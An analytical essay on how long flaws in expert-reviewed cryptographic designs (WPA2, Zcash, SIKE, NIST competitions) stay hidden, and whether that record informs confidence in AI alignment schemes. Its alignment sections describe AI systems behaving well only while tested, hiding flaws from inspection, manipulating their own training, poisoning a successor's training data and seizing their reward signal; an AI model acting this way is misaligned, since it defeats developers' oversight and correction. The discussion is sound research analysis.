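WPA2, which replaced WEP in 2004, begins each Wi-Fi session with a four-message handshake. The access point and the user's device each contribute a nonce, and both derive a fresh encryption key from the nonces and the network password. When the device receives message 3, it installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero, and confirms with message 4. Each packet's keystream depends on the key and the counter, so the counter must never repeat a value under the same key.

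*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the Wi-Fi handshake achieved its goals. Other cryptographers had proved the encryption secure as long as no counter value repeats under the same key. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), the only published attack on the handshake for over a decade was guessing the password.

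Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published such an attack in October 2017. The attacker blocks message 4, which confirms receipt of message 3, so the access point sends message 3 again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets its counter to zero. It encrypts new packets with keystreams it has already used, which exposes them to the same kind of attack as WEP. The result was worse on Android 6, where the device installed an all-zero key.

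The attack contradicts neither proof. The attacker never learns the key and can't forge a handshake message, as the 2005 proof established. But that proof didn't model when a device installs the key, so it couldn't rule out a second installation. The encryption proof assumed that counters never repeat, which the handshake didn't guarantee. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) says the flaw went unnoticed for so long because people examined the handshake and the encryption closely but separately, and because the standard was hard to obtain and imprecise about the handshake. The 1989 belief logic was similarly limited because it left out dishonest users.

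Vanhoef noticed the problem while putting off work on another paper. He was rereading code he knew well and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. The connection between proven parts is a natural place for product auditors to look. One contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Severe flaw in WPA2 protocol leaves Wi-Fi traffic open to eavesdropping*, described finding the cryptography in a product and then checking how the product uses it, because the holes are usually in how it is used.

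The first repairs rested on informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own repair and the one IEEE had adopted. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist within the model. Their model included key installation, retransmitted messages and a power-saving mode that attackers could exploit. They used it to reproduce the attacks and to prove that some of the newer repairs prevent them. The standard is more than three thousand pages long, which helps explain why nobody had done this sooner.

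### The Zcash parameters

The digital currency Zcash used a published cryptographic construction with a flaw that experts had overlooked. Zcash can hide who pays whom and how much. In place of these details, the sender attaches a short cryptographic proof that the payment is valid and creates no money. Checking this proof requires public parameters, which somebody has to compute from secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could fake proofs and so counterfeit money.

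The Zcash team therefore took great care over the secret numbers. According to Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019), six people each computed a share of the parameters in October 2016. An attacker would have had to corrupt all of them. The six removed the wireless chips from new computers, wrote the results to DVDs and destroyed the machines afterwards.

The error was in a 2014 paper whose method Zcash followed. The paper adapted an earlier proof system called Pinocchio, and its instructions for computing the parameters produced extra elements that honest users don't need. Gabizon (2019) showed in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that anyone with these elements and one valid proof can turn that proof into a proof of a different, false statement. In Zcash, an attacker could have used this to pass off counterfeit coins as genuine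 without stealing the secret numbers used to compute the parameters.

Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the mistake on 1 March 2018 while preparing a talk for the next day (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency*). Only four people knew about it until an upgrade fixed it on 28 October, SiliconANGLE (2019) reported. The extra elements were in a public record of the 2016 computation, so the company took the record offline and claimed to have deleted it by accident. It announced the flaw in February 2019, about five years after the paper's publication. Because Zcash hides amounts, an attacker could have counterfeited coins without anyone noticing.

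The 2014 variant had no full security proof. Its designers relied on its similarity to Pinocchio, but the extra elements were one of the differences between the two. In *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, Parno (2015) described a different way to create false proofs in the same family of constructions, but even after this expert attention, the extra elements went unnoticed for another three years. Gabizon proved that the scheme was secure, under certain conditions, once these elements were removed.

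Zcash later had a second counterfeiting flaw, in a newer part of the system called Orchard. It lasted from May 2022 until an emergency fix on 1 June 2026. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026) concedes that cryptography alone cannot establish whether anyone exploited the flaw, but considers exploitation unlikely, mainly because many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it for years. Someone could still have found it and kept quiet, as Gabizon's team did about the earlier flaw for eleven months.

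### The argument over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began the best-known critique of security proofs in 2004 with *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They objected to the term "provable security" because the theorems are conditional, and preferred "reductionist security argument". OAEP was one of their main examples. They asked how carefully anyone reads these proofs if a gap in the proof of such an important scheme could go unnoticed for years.

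They also argued that many correct proofs guarantee very little, because the reduction is too inefficient. Suppose the best known way to solve the hard problem takes 2^80 steps, and a reduction turns an attack of 2^40 steps into a solution of 2^100 steps. Such an attack could exist even if the problem is as hard as believed, because the solution it yields is slower than the best known one. OAEP has this limitation. Shoup conceded that the general reductions, including the one for his own improved scheme, gave no meaningful guarantee for the 1,024-bit RSA keys then in use. Boldyreva made a similar point about the repaired proof for RSA in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* (2009).

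Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in 2006 that Koblitz and Menezes misunderstood theoretical research in cryptography. Defenders of proofs generally accept that a proof can contain errors, but they argue that writing one forces the designer to state the goal, the attacker's powers and the assumptions, which gives reviewers something definite to check. Shoup considers even a proof with random oracles, which may not apply to real hash functions, "a good engineering principle".

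The record partly supports the defenders of security proofs. Inoue and Minematsu found the attack on OCB2 by studying its proof. Developers had deployed PLONK, a proof system similar in purpose to the one in Zcash, with only an informal argument that it kept users' secrets. In *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*, Sefranek found a vulnerability, helped fix it and then supplied the missing proof.

But a proof helps only if somebody checks it, and trust in a proof can discourage checking. Inoue and Minematsu took so long to suspect OCB2 itself because they believed the theorem. Minematsu concluded that the quality of a proof matters, but active checking by outsiders matters even more.

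### TLS 1.3: analysis before the standard

TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol behind secure websites, is the best evidence that proofs can help people find flaws sooner. The Internet Engineering Task Force developed it in public from 2014 to 2018, and researchers analysed the drafts as they appeared. In 2015 Cas Cremers and three colleagues modelled one draft in the proof tool Tamarin. They found that a proposed way for users to identify themselves later in a session would let a malicious server impersonate one of its users to another server. This is the same kind of relay attack as Lowe's on Needham-Schroeder, but the designers changed the draft before anyone relied on it.

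In 2019, seven months after the final TLS 1.3 standard was published, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack that the existing security proofs did not rule out. It affects devices that authenticate each other with a key agreed in advance. If a device can act as both client and server with the same key, an attacker can send the device's messages back to it, and the device will accept them as coming from its partner. The attack works because the messages don't identify the parties. The proofs did not cover it because they were based on the assumption that no device would play both roles.

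Seven months is still a very short discovery delay compared with thirteen years for WPA2. The proofs are not the only reason for the difference, because TLS 1.3 also had an open process and many expert reviewers. Cremers and colleagues observe that it was also easier to analyse than WPA2, which shares counters among several mechanisms that interact in unexpected ways.

### Guarantees for alignment schemes

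Some alignment proposals are meant to provide mathematical guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a model of the world, a precise definition of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI system will stay within them. The theorems about debate guarantee only that an honest debater can win under stated conditions.

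Proof-checking software could remove much of the risk of errors in the argument. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it would have rejected KINDI's false lemma and the unjustified steps in OAEP and OCB2. It would not have stopped the attack on WPA2, because the 2005 theorem was true. A proof about an AI system that acts in the world needs a model that covers far more than a model of a Wi-Fi standard does, and a checker can't detect what the model leaves out. The definition of acceptable effects could also be incomplete.

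Debate could also fail as WPA2 did, where two parts meet. Here the parts are the theorems about the game and the training that has to produce debaters who play it well. Even if researchers got both parts right, they would still have to prove that training delivers exactly what the theorems assume. The theorems' assumptions about human judges also need testing, which no proof can do. A reviewer who checked only the mathematics would miss a mismatch between the training and the theorems, or a false assumption about the judges.

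## How often reviewed designs break and how long it takes

The flaws in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, OCB2 and WPA2 each stayed hidden for more than twelve years. People remember them for that reason, which makes them a poor guide to how often reviewed designs fail or how long a typical flaw lasts.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Flaws found quickly rarely become famous, so a list of well-known cases overstates the usual delay before a flaw is found. For example, Liénardy reported forgeries against XOCB the same year its designers presented it, and few people outside cryptography have heard of it. Such a list also leaves out every cipher that worked as promised.

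Because some flaws have not been found yet, the known cases understate both how often reviewed designs are flawed and how long flaws take to find. Suppose that 100 designs, all published 17 years ago, each contain a flaw that reviewers have a 2% chance of finding in any given year. These flaws would take about 50 years to find on average. By now reviewers would have found about 29 of them, after an average of eight years, and the other 71 designs would still appear sound.

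A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 shows that such gaps in the record exist (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased AI models, each company found flaws in cryptography that internet users rely on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies did not name the algorithms, but a list of flawed designs made a few months earlier would presumably have omitted them.

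A base rate needs complete lists of comparable designs, not a longer list of failures.

### Break rates in the NIST competitions

NIST's competitions provide such lists. Designers submit complete specifications, anyone may publish attacks on them, and NIST drops candidates over several rounds until it chooses one or more winners. Fluri and colleagues collected 183 candidates from four competitions for their benchmark, CryptanalysisBench. The most recent of the four competitions is for post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

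| Competition | Candidates in the sample | Eliminated in round 1 | Eliminated in round 2 | Went further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (ciphers), 1997–2000 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| SHA-3 (hash functions), 2008–2012 | 50 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Lightweight encryption, 2019–2023 | 55 | 24 | 22 | 9 |
| Post-quantum schemes, since 2016 | 63 | 37 | 15 | 11 |
| All | 183 | 108 | 46 | 29 |

Of the 183 candidates, 47 (26%) have a known practical break. Of these, 46 are among the 154 designs that NIST eliminated in the first two rounds. The other is SIKE, one of the 29 that went further.

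The rates of 46 in 154 and one in 29 differ partly because a candidate broken early in the contest does not advance. The second figure is also slightly too low because it leaves out Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 that became a finalist in the post-quantum competition. In 2022 Ward Beullens recovered a secret key for Rainbow's smallest version in about two days on a laptop. The larger versions remained unbroken, which may be why Fluri and colleagues did not count it. Including Rainbow raises the figure to two in 29, or 7%.

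The sample excludes every winner except AES. None of the others has a known practical break, so including them would lower the overall rate by about one percentage point. Leaving out theoretical breaks matters more. Fluri and colleagues count schemes with only theoretical breaks as unbroken, because nobody can run the attacks.

The unbroken designs may not all be sound either. Cryptographers lose interest in a candidate once NIST drops it, and Fluri and colleagues think it plausible that some dropped candidates have practical flaws that nobody has looked for. The AI models they tested broke several. The round in which a design left the competition also doesn't show when it was broken. NIST dropped KINDI in the first round, years before an AI model found the false lemma in its security proof.

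The competitions cover only primitives. Needham-Schroeder, WEP and WPA2 are protocols, and nobody has a comparable list of every protocol that experts have reviewed, so the base rate of breaks in reviewed protocols is unknown.

The 26% also combines designers' mistakes with flaws that reviewers missed. Most candidates had received little outside scrutiny when they entered, so an early break shows only that the designer made a mistake. Designs that survived a period of public attack provide better evidence about reviewers. In 2023, Bernstein examined what happened to such designs in the post-quantum competition. He counted a submission as broken if known attacks made its smallest proposed version easier to break than AES-128, the lowest strength that NIST accepted.

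| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first round | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not broken during the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

The first round lasted a little over a year. A quarter of the designs still unbroken at the end of it had been broken about four years later. That rate is much higher than the 7% for late-stage candidates in the larger sample, mainly because Bernstein also counted theoretical breaks and started from an earlier stage. Post-quantum schemes also tend to rely on newer mathematics than ciphers and hash functions do.

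Oddly, the designs NIST picked did worse than the survivors as a whole. NIST's experts may have chosen badly, but more likely cryptanalysts found more of the flaws in those designs because they concentrate on designs still in the running. If so, the designs NIST passed over have more undiscovered flaws, and 36% is the better estimate of the share of survivors that were unsound. Bernstein warned that true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

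These figures support premise 3, that hidden flaws in reviewed designs are reasonably common, at least for new public-key schemes after about a year of review. They are weaker evidence that flaws usually last for decades. Of the 33 failures, 21 came during the first round, and most of the broken designs never protected anybody's data.

### SIKE: eleven years of study and an hour of computing

SIKE is the main exception among the practical breaks. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the key exchange it is based on in 2011. Cryptographers had studied it for eleven years when NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round in early July 2022. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE later that month.

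The scheme uses isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that preserve the addition of points. Alice and Bob start with the same public curve. Each applies a secret isogeny and publishes the resulting curve. Each then applies a matching secret isogeny to the other's curve, and both arrive at essentially the same curve, from which they compute a shared key. An eavesdropper sees the starting curve and the two published ones, but as far as anyone knows, finding a secret isogeny from those curves alone is hard, even for a quantum computer.

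But Alice can't continue from Bob's curve unless she knows where his isogeny sends certain points, so Bob publishes the images of those points too, and Alice does the same for him. This gives an eavesdropper more information than they would have in the problem that people believed to be hard.

Castryck and Decru recovered Bob's secret from this extra information one step at a time. They guessed the first step of his isogeny and used the published points to join two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional surface. They then applied a known series of maps to the surface. If the guess was right, the surface split into two curves again, which almost certainly would not happen if the guess was wrong. Once they had the first step, they could test guesses for the next.

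The test relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before the scheme existed. Recovering a key took about an hour on a single processor core for the smallest version of SIKE and less than a day for the largest. Anthropic cites the case as a precedent for late discoveries in NIST's competitions.

The SIKE break is stronger evidence about expert review than WEP is, because able people had been trying to break the scheme and had already studied the published points that the attack used. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that these points weakened some variants of the design, though not the version in SIKE. Jao said after the break that cryptographers could have noticed the attack at any time, and that they do not understand much of the deep mathematics already in print. Few people both knew Kani's theorem and had reason to think about key exchange.

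SIKE was quick to remove after it was broken, because NIST had not standardised it and its designers soon declared it insecure. Isogeny schemes that do not publish the images of torsion points survived the attack.

### What years without a break are worth

A design still unbroken after 17 years deserves more trust than one unbroken after two years. A simple model shows how much more, and how strongly that depends on what kinds of flaw are possible.

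Let p be the probability that a newly published design has a serious flaw, and let r be the yearly rate at which reviewers find such a flaw. A flawed design gets through t years without anyone reporting the flaw with probability e^(-rt). A sound design always gets through. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a design is flawed after t quiet years is:

p·e^(-rt) / (p·e^(-rt) + 1 − p)

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The first case uses p = 0.5, close to the share of post-quantum submissions that Bernstein counted as broken, and r = 0.2, meaning reviewers take five years on average to find a flaw. The second case keeps r = 0.2 for half of the possible flaws and uses r = 0.02, or 50 years on average, for the other half.

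| Years without a reported flaw | Chance of a flaw if all have r = 0.2 | Chance of a flaw if half have r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 17 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

After 17 years without a discovered flaw, the design is almost certainly sound under the first assumption but has more than a one in four chance of being flawed under the second. Two such years provide little evidence about which assumption is right, because that outcome is nearly as likely under one as under the other.

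The second assumption also explains long delays. Reviewers find the easy flaws early, so almost any flaw that surfaces after a long delay is a hard one. Hard flaws are half of all flaws at publication, but 86% of those still hidden after ten years and 96% after 17.

Many of these flaws are easy for anyone in the field to understand once they are pointed out. Lowe's attack takes six messages, the forgery against OCB2 takes a few XORs, and the attack on WPA2 begins by blocking one message. Reviewers missed them because they were looking for other problems, such as an outsider on the network, a weak cipher or a stolen key. The value of r therefore depends on the reviewers as much as on the flaw, and it can jump when somebody asks a new question. Abadi and Lowe exposed flaws in two old protocols about a year apart, after researchers had begun to consider dishonest users. Within weeks of Castryck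 and Decru's paper, other mathematicians had extended their attack to versions of the scheme that the original attack did not cover.

For the same reason, calendar time is a bad measure of t. Hardly any cryptographers examined WEP between 1997 and 2000, so r was close to zero, and three years without a reported flaw barely changed the probability that it had one. The years after NIST dropped KINDI are also weak evidence of its security. The model also assumes that whoever finds a flaw publishes it, but the designers of DES and the makers of Flame did not publish what they found.

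Ross Anderson reached a related result in 2002 from the theory of how software becomes more reliable as testers remove its bugs. A large program has many bugs, and some take much longer to find than others. Suppose that as many bugs take 10 to 100 hours of testing to find as take 100 to 1,000, and so on up the scale. After t hours, testers have removed most of the bugs that take less than t hours to find. The rest appear at a combined rate of about K/t, where K is a constant.

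Reliability then improves much more slowly than the single-rate model implies. With r = 0.2 for every flaw, the expected number of discoveries per year falls to about a seventh between the tenth year and the twentieth, while under Anderson's rule it only halves. Getting a program to fail only once in a million hours takes roughly a million hours of testing, because shorter tests are likely to miss the rare bugs.

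Anderson's rule assumes a large number of bugs, and a cipher may have one serious flaw or none, so the rule fits a population of designs better than any single one. Bernstein's counts roughly fit the rule, with 21 breaks in the first round and then 12 over the next four years, or about three a year. But breaks would also decline if every design had the same chance of being broken each year, because broken designs leave the pool, and 33 breaks are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

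### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A security proof can reduce p for a new design before it has any record. The proof may come with a tiny probability that an attacker succeeds, such as 2^-80. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in 2010 why nobody should take such a number as the actual risk. They were writing about unlikely disasters in general, and discussed arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could not destroy the Earth.

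Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

The argument gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. When that is very small, the total chance of disaster depends mostly on the chance that the argument is unsound and disaster occurs.

Suppose a proof limits an attacker's chance of breaking a design to 2^-80, or about 10^-24. Suppose also that one proof in 50 of this type has a serious error, and that an attacker can break one in ten of the designs whose proofs are wrong. The chance of a break due to a wrong proof is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500. Both inputs are invented, but the 2^-80 would be negligible in comparison for any realistic choice. Proving a bound of 2^-160 instead would not make users measurably safer, but a second careful reading of the proof might.

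The factor P(X | not A) matters because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion. RSA-OAEP and OCB2 both had flawed security proofs, but only OCB2 was insecure.

Ord and colleagues divided the ways an argument can fail into a wrong theory (as with SIKE), a wrong model (WPA2) and a wrong calculation (KINDI). They also recommended using several independent arguments, because they are less likely to all be wrong. This helps only if the arguments would fail for different reasons. For example, if two proofs both assume that users are honest, neither rules out an attack by a dishonest user.

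The formula's weakness is that someone has to estimate P(not A), the probability that the proof is faulty. The NIST competition results don't provide this figure, because they show how many designs were broken, not how many proofs were faulty. Even a user who can't say whether it is one in ten or one in a thousand can conclude that it is far larger than 2^-80.

### Designs that have lasted

AES is the standard example of a design that is trusted because it has withstood attempts to break it. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen submitted it to NIST in 1998, and experts have probably studied it more than any other cipher. The best published attack on all ten rounds of AES-128, the version with the shortest key, is still only about four times faster than trying every key.

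The weaknesses announced in December 2026 do not appear to change this, although the two companies have not explicitly said that AES is unaffected. They recommend switching to NIST's post-quantum standards, which replace public-key algorithms and leave AES in place. AES is also absent from the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators on 2 December to look for in their systems, but this is weak evidence because the list covers only key exchange, signatures and certificates, and nobody uses AES alone for those.

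Elliptic curves had a comparable reputation. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed using them for cryptography in 1985, and curves with 256-bit coordinates now protect much of the web. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA's list omits only two curves, the larger P-384 and P-521. He takes the omission of P-384 as a sign that the attack works best against smaller curves. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA credits AI companies with the discovery and reports no progress in building quantum computers.

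Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already required P-384 or large RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. But the next day Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256. A deadline little more than three months away for one specific curve is evidence for Valsorda's reading, though it does not show what the weakness is.

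If he is right, the unexplained seeds that the NSA supplied for P-256 were not the problem, because he also suspects Curve25519, which Bernstein designed without the agency. The flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography as a whole would have taken about 41 years to discover. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.2 for every flaw, the chance that a design is flawed after 41 years in which nobody finds a flaw is about one in 3,600. If half the flaws have r = 0.02 instead, the chance is 18%. One discovery can't show that the second set of numbers is right, but people who assumed that every flaw was easy to find would have been far too confident.

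RSA, published in 1977, is older still, and its status is less clear. Valsorda notes that the NSA accepts it as a stopgap where post-quantum signatures are not yet available. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume the discovery affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Prince may know more than Valsorda, or he may simply be telling a wide audience to replace both.

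The post-quantum replacements have a much shorter record. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the agency's advice because the algorithms are all relatively new. Designers submitted the two main ones, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, to NIST's competition in 2017. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

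Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography days before the NSA's advisory. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, but the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice schemes. Valsorda is somewhat reassured that the AI companies looked and found nothing worse.

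Four decades of attacks on elliptic curves are stronger evidence of security than nine years of attacks on ML-KEM, as long as neither design has a known weakness. If elliptic curves have one, ML-KEM's shorter record is the better evidence. Website operators do not have to rely on ML-KEM alone. Google recommends a hybrid that combines it with the elliptic curve Curve25519, so an eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic.

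## Whether the comparison holds for alignment

Long-hidden flaws in cryptography are evidence about alignment only if alignment schemes resemble ciphers and protocols in the ways that determine whether reviewers find a flaw. Alignment researchers have argued about this for years, often on LessWrong, an online forum. They usually compare alignment with computer security as a whole, so some of their examples concern carelessly written software rather than expert-reviewed designs.

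### The case for a security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for the comparison in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). It is a conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional.

Coral distinguishes accidents from attacks. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10^2400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, only one input in 10^2300 is harmful, and random inputs sent at a billion a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. Coral adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the search, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined.

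Most programmers can manage what Coral calls ordinary paranoia, imagining attacks and blocking each one. Someone with a security mindset looks for the assumptions that safety depends on and tries to remove them. A paranoid programmer might encrypt the file of users' passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral would store only a hash of each password. The system doesn't accept a hash as a password, so security would no longer depend on keeping the file hidden.

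Yudkowsky applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. When told that an AGI was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight, he answered that developers should not have to guess and should instead build the system to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* (2023), MIRI has also argued that designing a smarter-than-human AI that isn't an adversary puts much the same strain on designers as an intelligent adversary puts on cryptographers.

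In *Security Mindset*, the pseudonymous elspood (2022) drew on more than twenty years of professional work attacking and defending software. One client's website had a flaw that let attackers insert their own code into its pages. elspood reported it every year, and each time the client added a filter that blocked only the latest example. The proper fix was to convert whatever users typed so that browsers would display it instead of running it. The software industry learned this only after many failed attempts. elspood doubts that alignment researchers will see as many real examples, because the first serious one could be fatal.

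Wei Dai learned a similar lesson as an intern in a software company's cryptography department. A colleague elsewhere in the company wanted to use a random number generator he had invented. Dai had no experience of attacking such designs but quickly broke it, and the colleague gave up. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (Dai, 2025), he asks alignment researchers to be equally wary of relying on their own answers to philosophical questions. One commenter objected that this is good advice for engineers but bad for researchers, who are supposed to invent things. Dai replied that people should keep inventing, but should not build anything highly consequential on an idea until others have reviewed it extensively.

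These two stories are weak evidence that expert review fails. Review worked on the random number generator, since the first person assigned to attack it succeeded. In the other story, elspood's client already knew about the flaw and ignored it. Dai's colleague, like Schneier's client with the homemade ciphers, shows that designers overrate their own work. The comparison has to rely on cases such as OCB2 and SIKE for flaws that competent people looked for and missed.

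### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, thinks that intuitions from computer security mislead people about machine learning. His main argument, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023), is that attackers adapt to a defence, but a training algorithm will not change its behaviour to defeat a training method. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will therefore soon block almost none, while a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time is close to a full solution.

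Pope also thinks that a security mindset is a terrible guide to raising children with good values, and that child-rearing is a better model for training AI. One reply on LessWrong pointed out that parents childproof their homes. But childproofing protects children from hazards and does little to form their values.

He also argues from history. Learning theorists once had good reasons to expect that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new, yet the networks worked. One such case doesn't show that pessimists are usually wrong, but the cryptographic record leaves out cases like it because it consists only of designs that experts trusted and shouldn't have.

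### Whether there is an adversary

Pope accepts that alignment schemes face adversaries once a model is in use, because users write prompts designed to make chatbots break their rules. But he observed in 2023 that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts by itself. He also concedes that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argues that an AI that does not exist yet cannot interfere with the work of preventing it. Some researchers fear that a model could acquire its own goals partway through training and then manipulate the rest of its training. Pope rejects this theory, partly because he thinks the model would have few ways to do so.

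*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (Pace, 2019) compares an AI system that would turn against its developers to a badly built bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits until it can bring itself down. Inspecting part of such a system might not help, because the system may just act where it isn't inspected, as prisoners watched in one office block may dig their tunnel from another.

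A model may be able to recognise a test and behave well until it ends, which no algorithm in the cryptographic record could do. The makers of Flame kept what they knew about MD5 secret, but MD5 itself behaved the same whether or not anyone was testing it. If a model can hide a flaw this way, reviewers are less likely to find it in any given year, and it could go undiscovered for longer than a comparable flaw in a cipher.

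*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From* argues that adversarial pressure doesn't require a hostile agent. Safety measures fail when an assumption behind them is false, and a capable AI is built to learn what is true. For example, if developers delete dangerous information from the training data, the model might infer it from what is missing. This explains how a model could discover a flaw but not why it would exploit one. It would do so only if exploiting the flaw served one of its goals or if its training rewarded it.

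Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, took a middle position in his exchange with Pace. He thought a random failure could create a strong adversary working against developers' safeguards, though he did not expect one from the start. Such an adversary would be hard to correct, so failures have to be very rare. By that standard, Pope's 99% may be too low. If developers trained 100 systems and each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%.

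Human attackers could shorten the delay before a flaw is found. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects an adversary will probably engineer any serious AGI failure before it arises naturally. That would warn developers early, but only about failures that outsiders can trigger and then reveal.

Alignment schemes could also contain deliberate flaws like the one in Dual EC. An outsider could poison the training data, or a misaligned AI could plant a flaw if developers asked it to prepare training data for its successor. The developers would have to trust the AI's data, as users of Dual EC had to trust the constants the NSA supplied.

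### Whether anyone can state the goal

The goal of a signature scheme fits in one sentence: nobody without the private key should be able to produce a valid signature on a new message. AI developers have no comparable statement of what they want from a system, because they can't list in advance what they would intend in every situation.

Some of what they leave out is philosophical. Dai argues that if there are objective moral truths, developers should build an AI that discovers and follows them, but that the same design could be disastrous if there are none. Developers who assume that people cannot be wrong about their own values will see no need for an AI to help people think about those values, which could also be disastrous if the assumption is false. Dai suspects that many researchers build one of these views into their schemes without noticing.

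This is alignment's counterpart to the Needham-Schroeder protocol's unstated assumption that its users were honest. Lowe could expose that problem with six messages and fix it by adding a name, but nobody can settle in that way whether objective moral truths exist. Dai therefore recommends schemes that would turn out acceptably whichever view is correct, which is Coral's method of removing an assumption instead of defending it.

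Some LessWrong commenters argue that alignment is an easier target than security. A password check must accept one string and reject all others, but AI systems might differ widely in character and still be acceptable, as people do. If so, fewer alignment schemes are seriously flawed. A vague goal still makes any flaws harder to find, because a reviewer who sees odd behaviour can't be sure it is a failure. Debate has less of this problem, since its theorems give the conditions under which the honest side should win.

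### Whether anyone can check a break

Pope and Dai agree that alignment researchers rarely get conclusive proof that a scheme is broken, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Pope gives the example of Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that developers train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then reward more intelligent machines for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope also doubts that the plan would work, but does not think this objection refutes it. The objection assumes that a trained system will seek to maximise its reward, which Pope thinks is false of realistic systems.

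Experiments have not always settled such disputes. Some researchers worried about "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that exploit flaws in a training process to preserve themselves. A LessWrong user produced one in an artificial example with 16 dimensions. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini increased the number of dimensions to 1,000, still far fewer than a real network has, and got very different results. These weakly suggested that demons become rarer as systems grow, but people disagreed about what either experiment meant.

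Pope concludes that alignment researchers should not adopt security's practice of identifying experts by what they have broken. Dai sees the lack of clean attacks as a reason for pessimism. He could make his colleague abandon the random number generator by breaking it, but someone with a mistaken philosophical position can accept any awkward consequence and keep holding it.

Both views could be right, since a field without clear breaks will reject some sound schemes and keep some bad ones. The discovery delay is also harder to define, because someone may describe a flaw in an essay years before anyone can test whether it is real. Anyone measuring the delay then has to choose whether it ended with the essay or the test.

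Exact proposals are easier to judge. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal, though no real computer could run it. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal. Nick Hay and colleagues pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This follows from the specification, so readers could check it without agreeing on how trained networks behave.

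Several LessWrong commenters want to borrow a stricter rule from security, under which people get credit for finding a feared flaw only after they demonstrate it, at least on a toy program. They argue that people remember correct warnings and forget false alarms, which encourages experts to predict every possible disaster. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) similarly criticises Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence. Others reply that image classifiers, Go programs and chatbots have failed against simple attacks. The sceptics answer that most of these failures have nothing to do with an AI's values.

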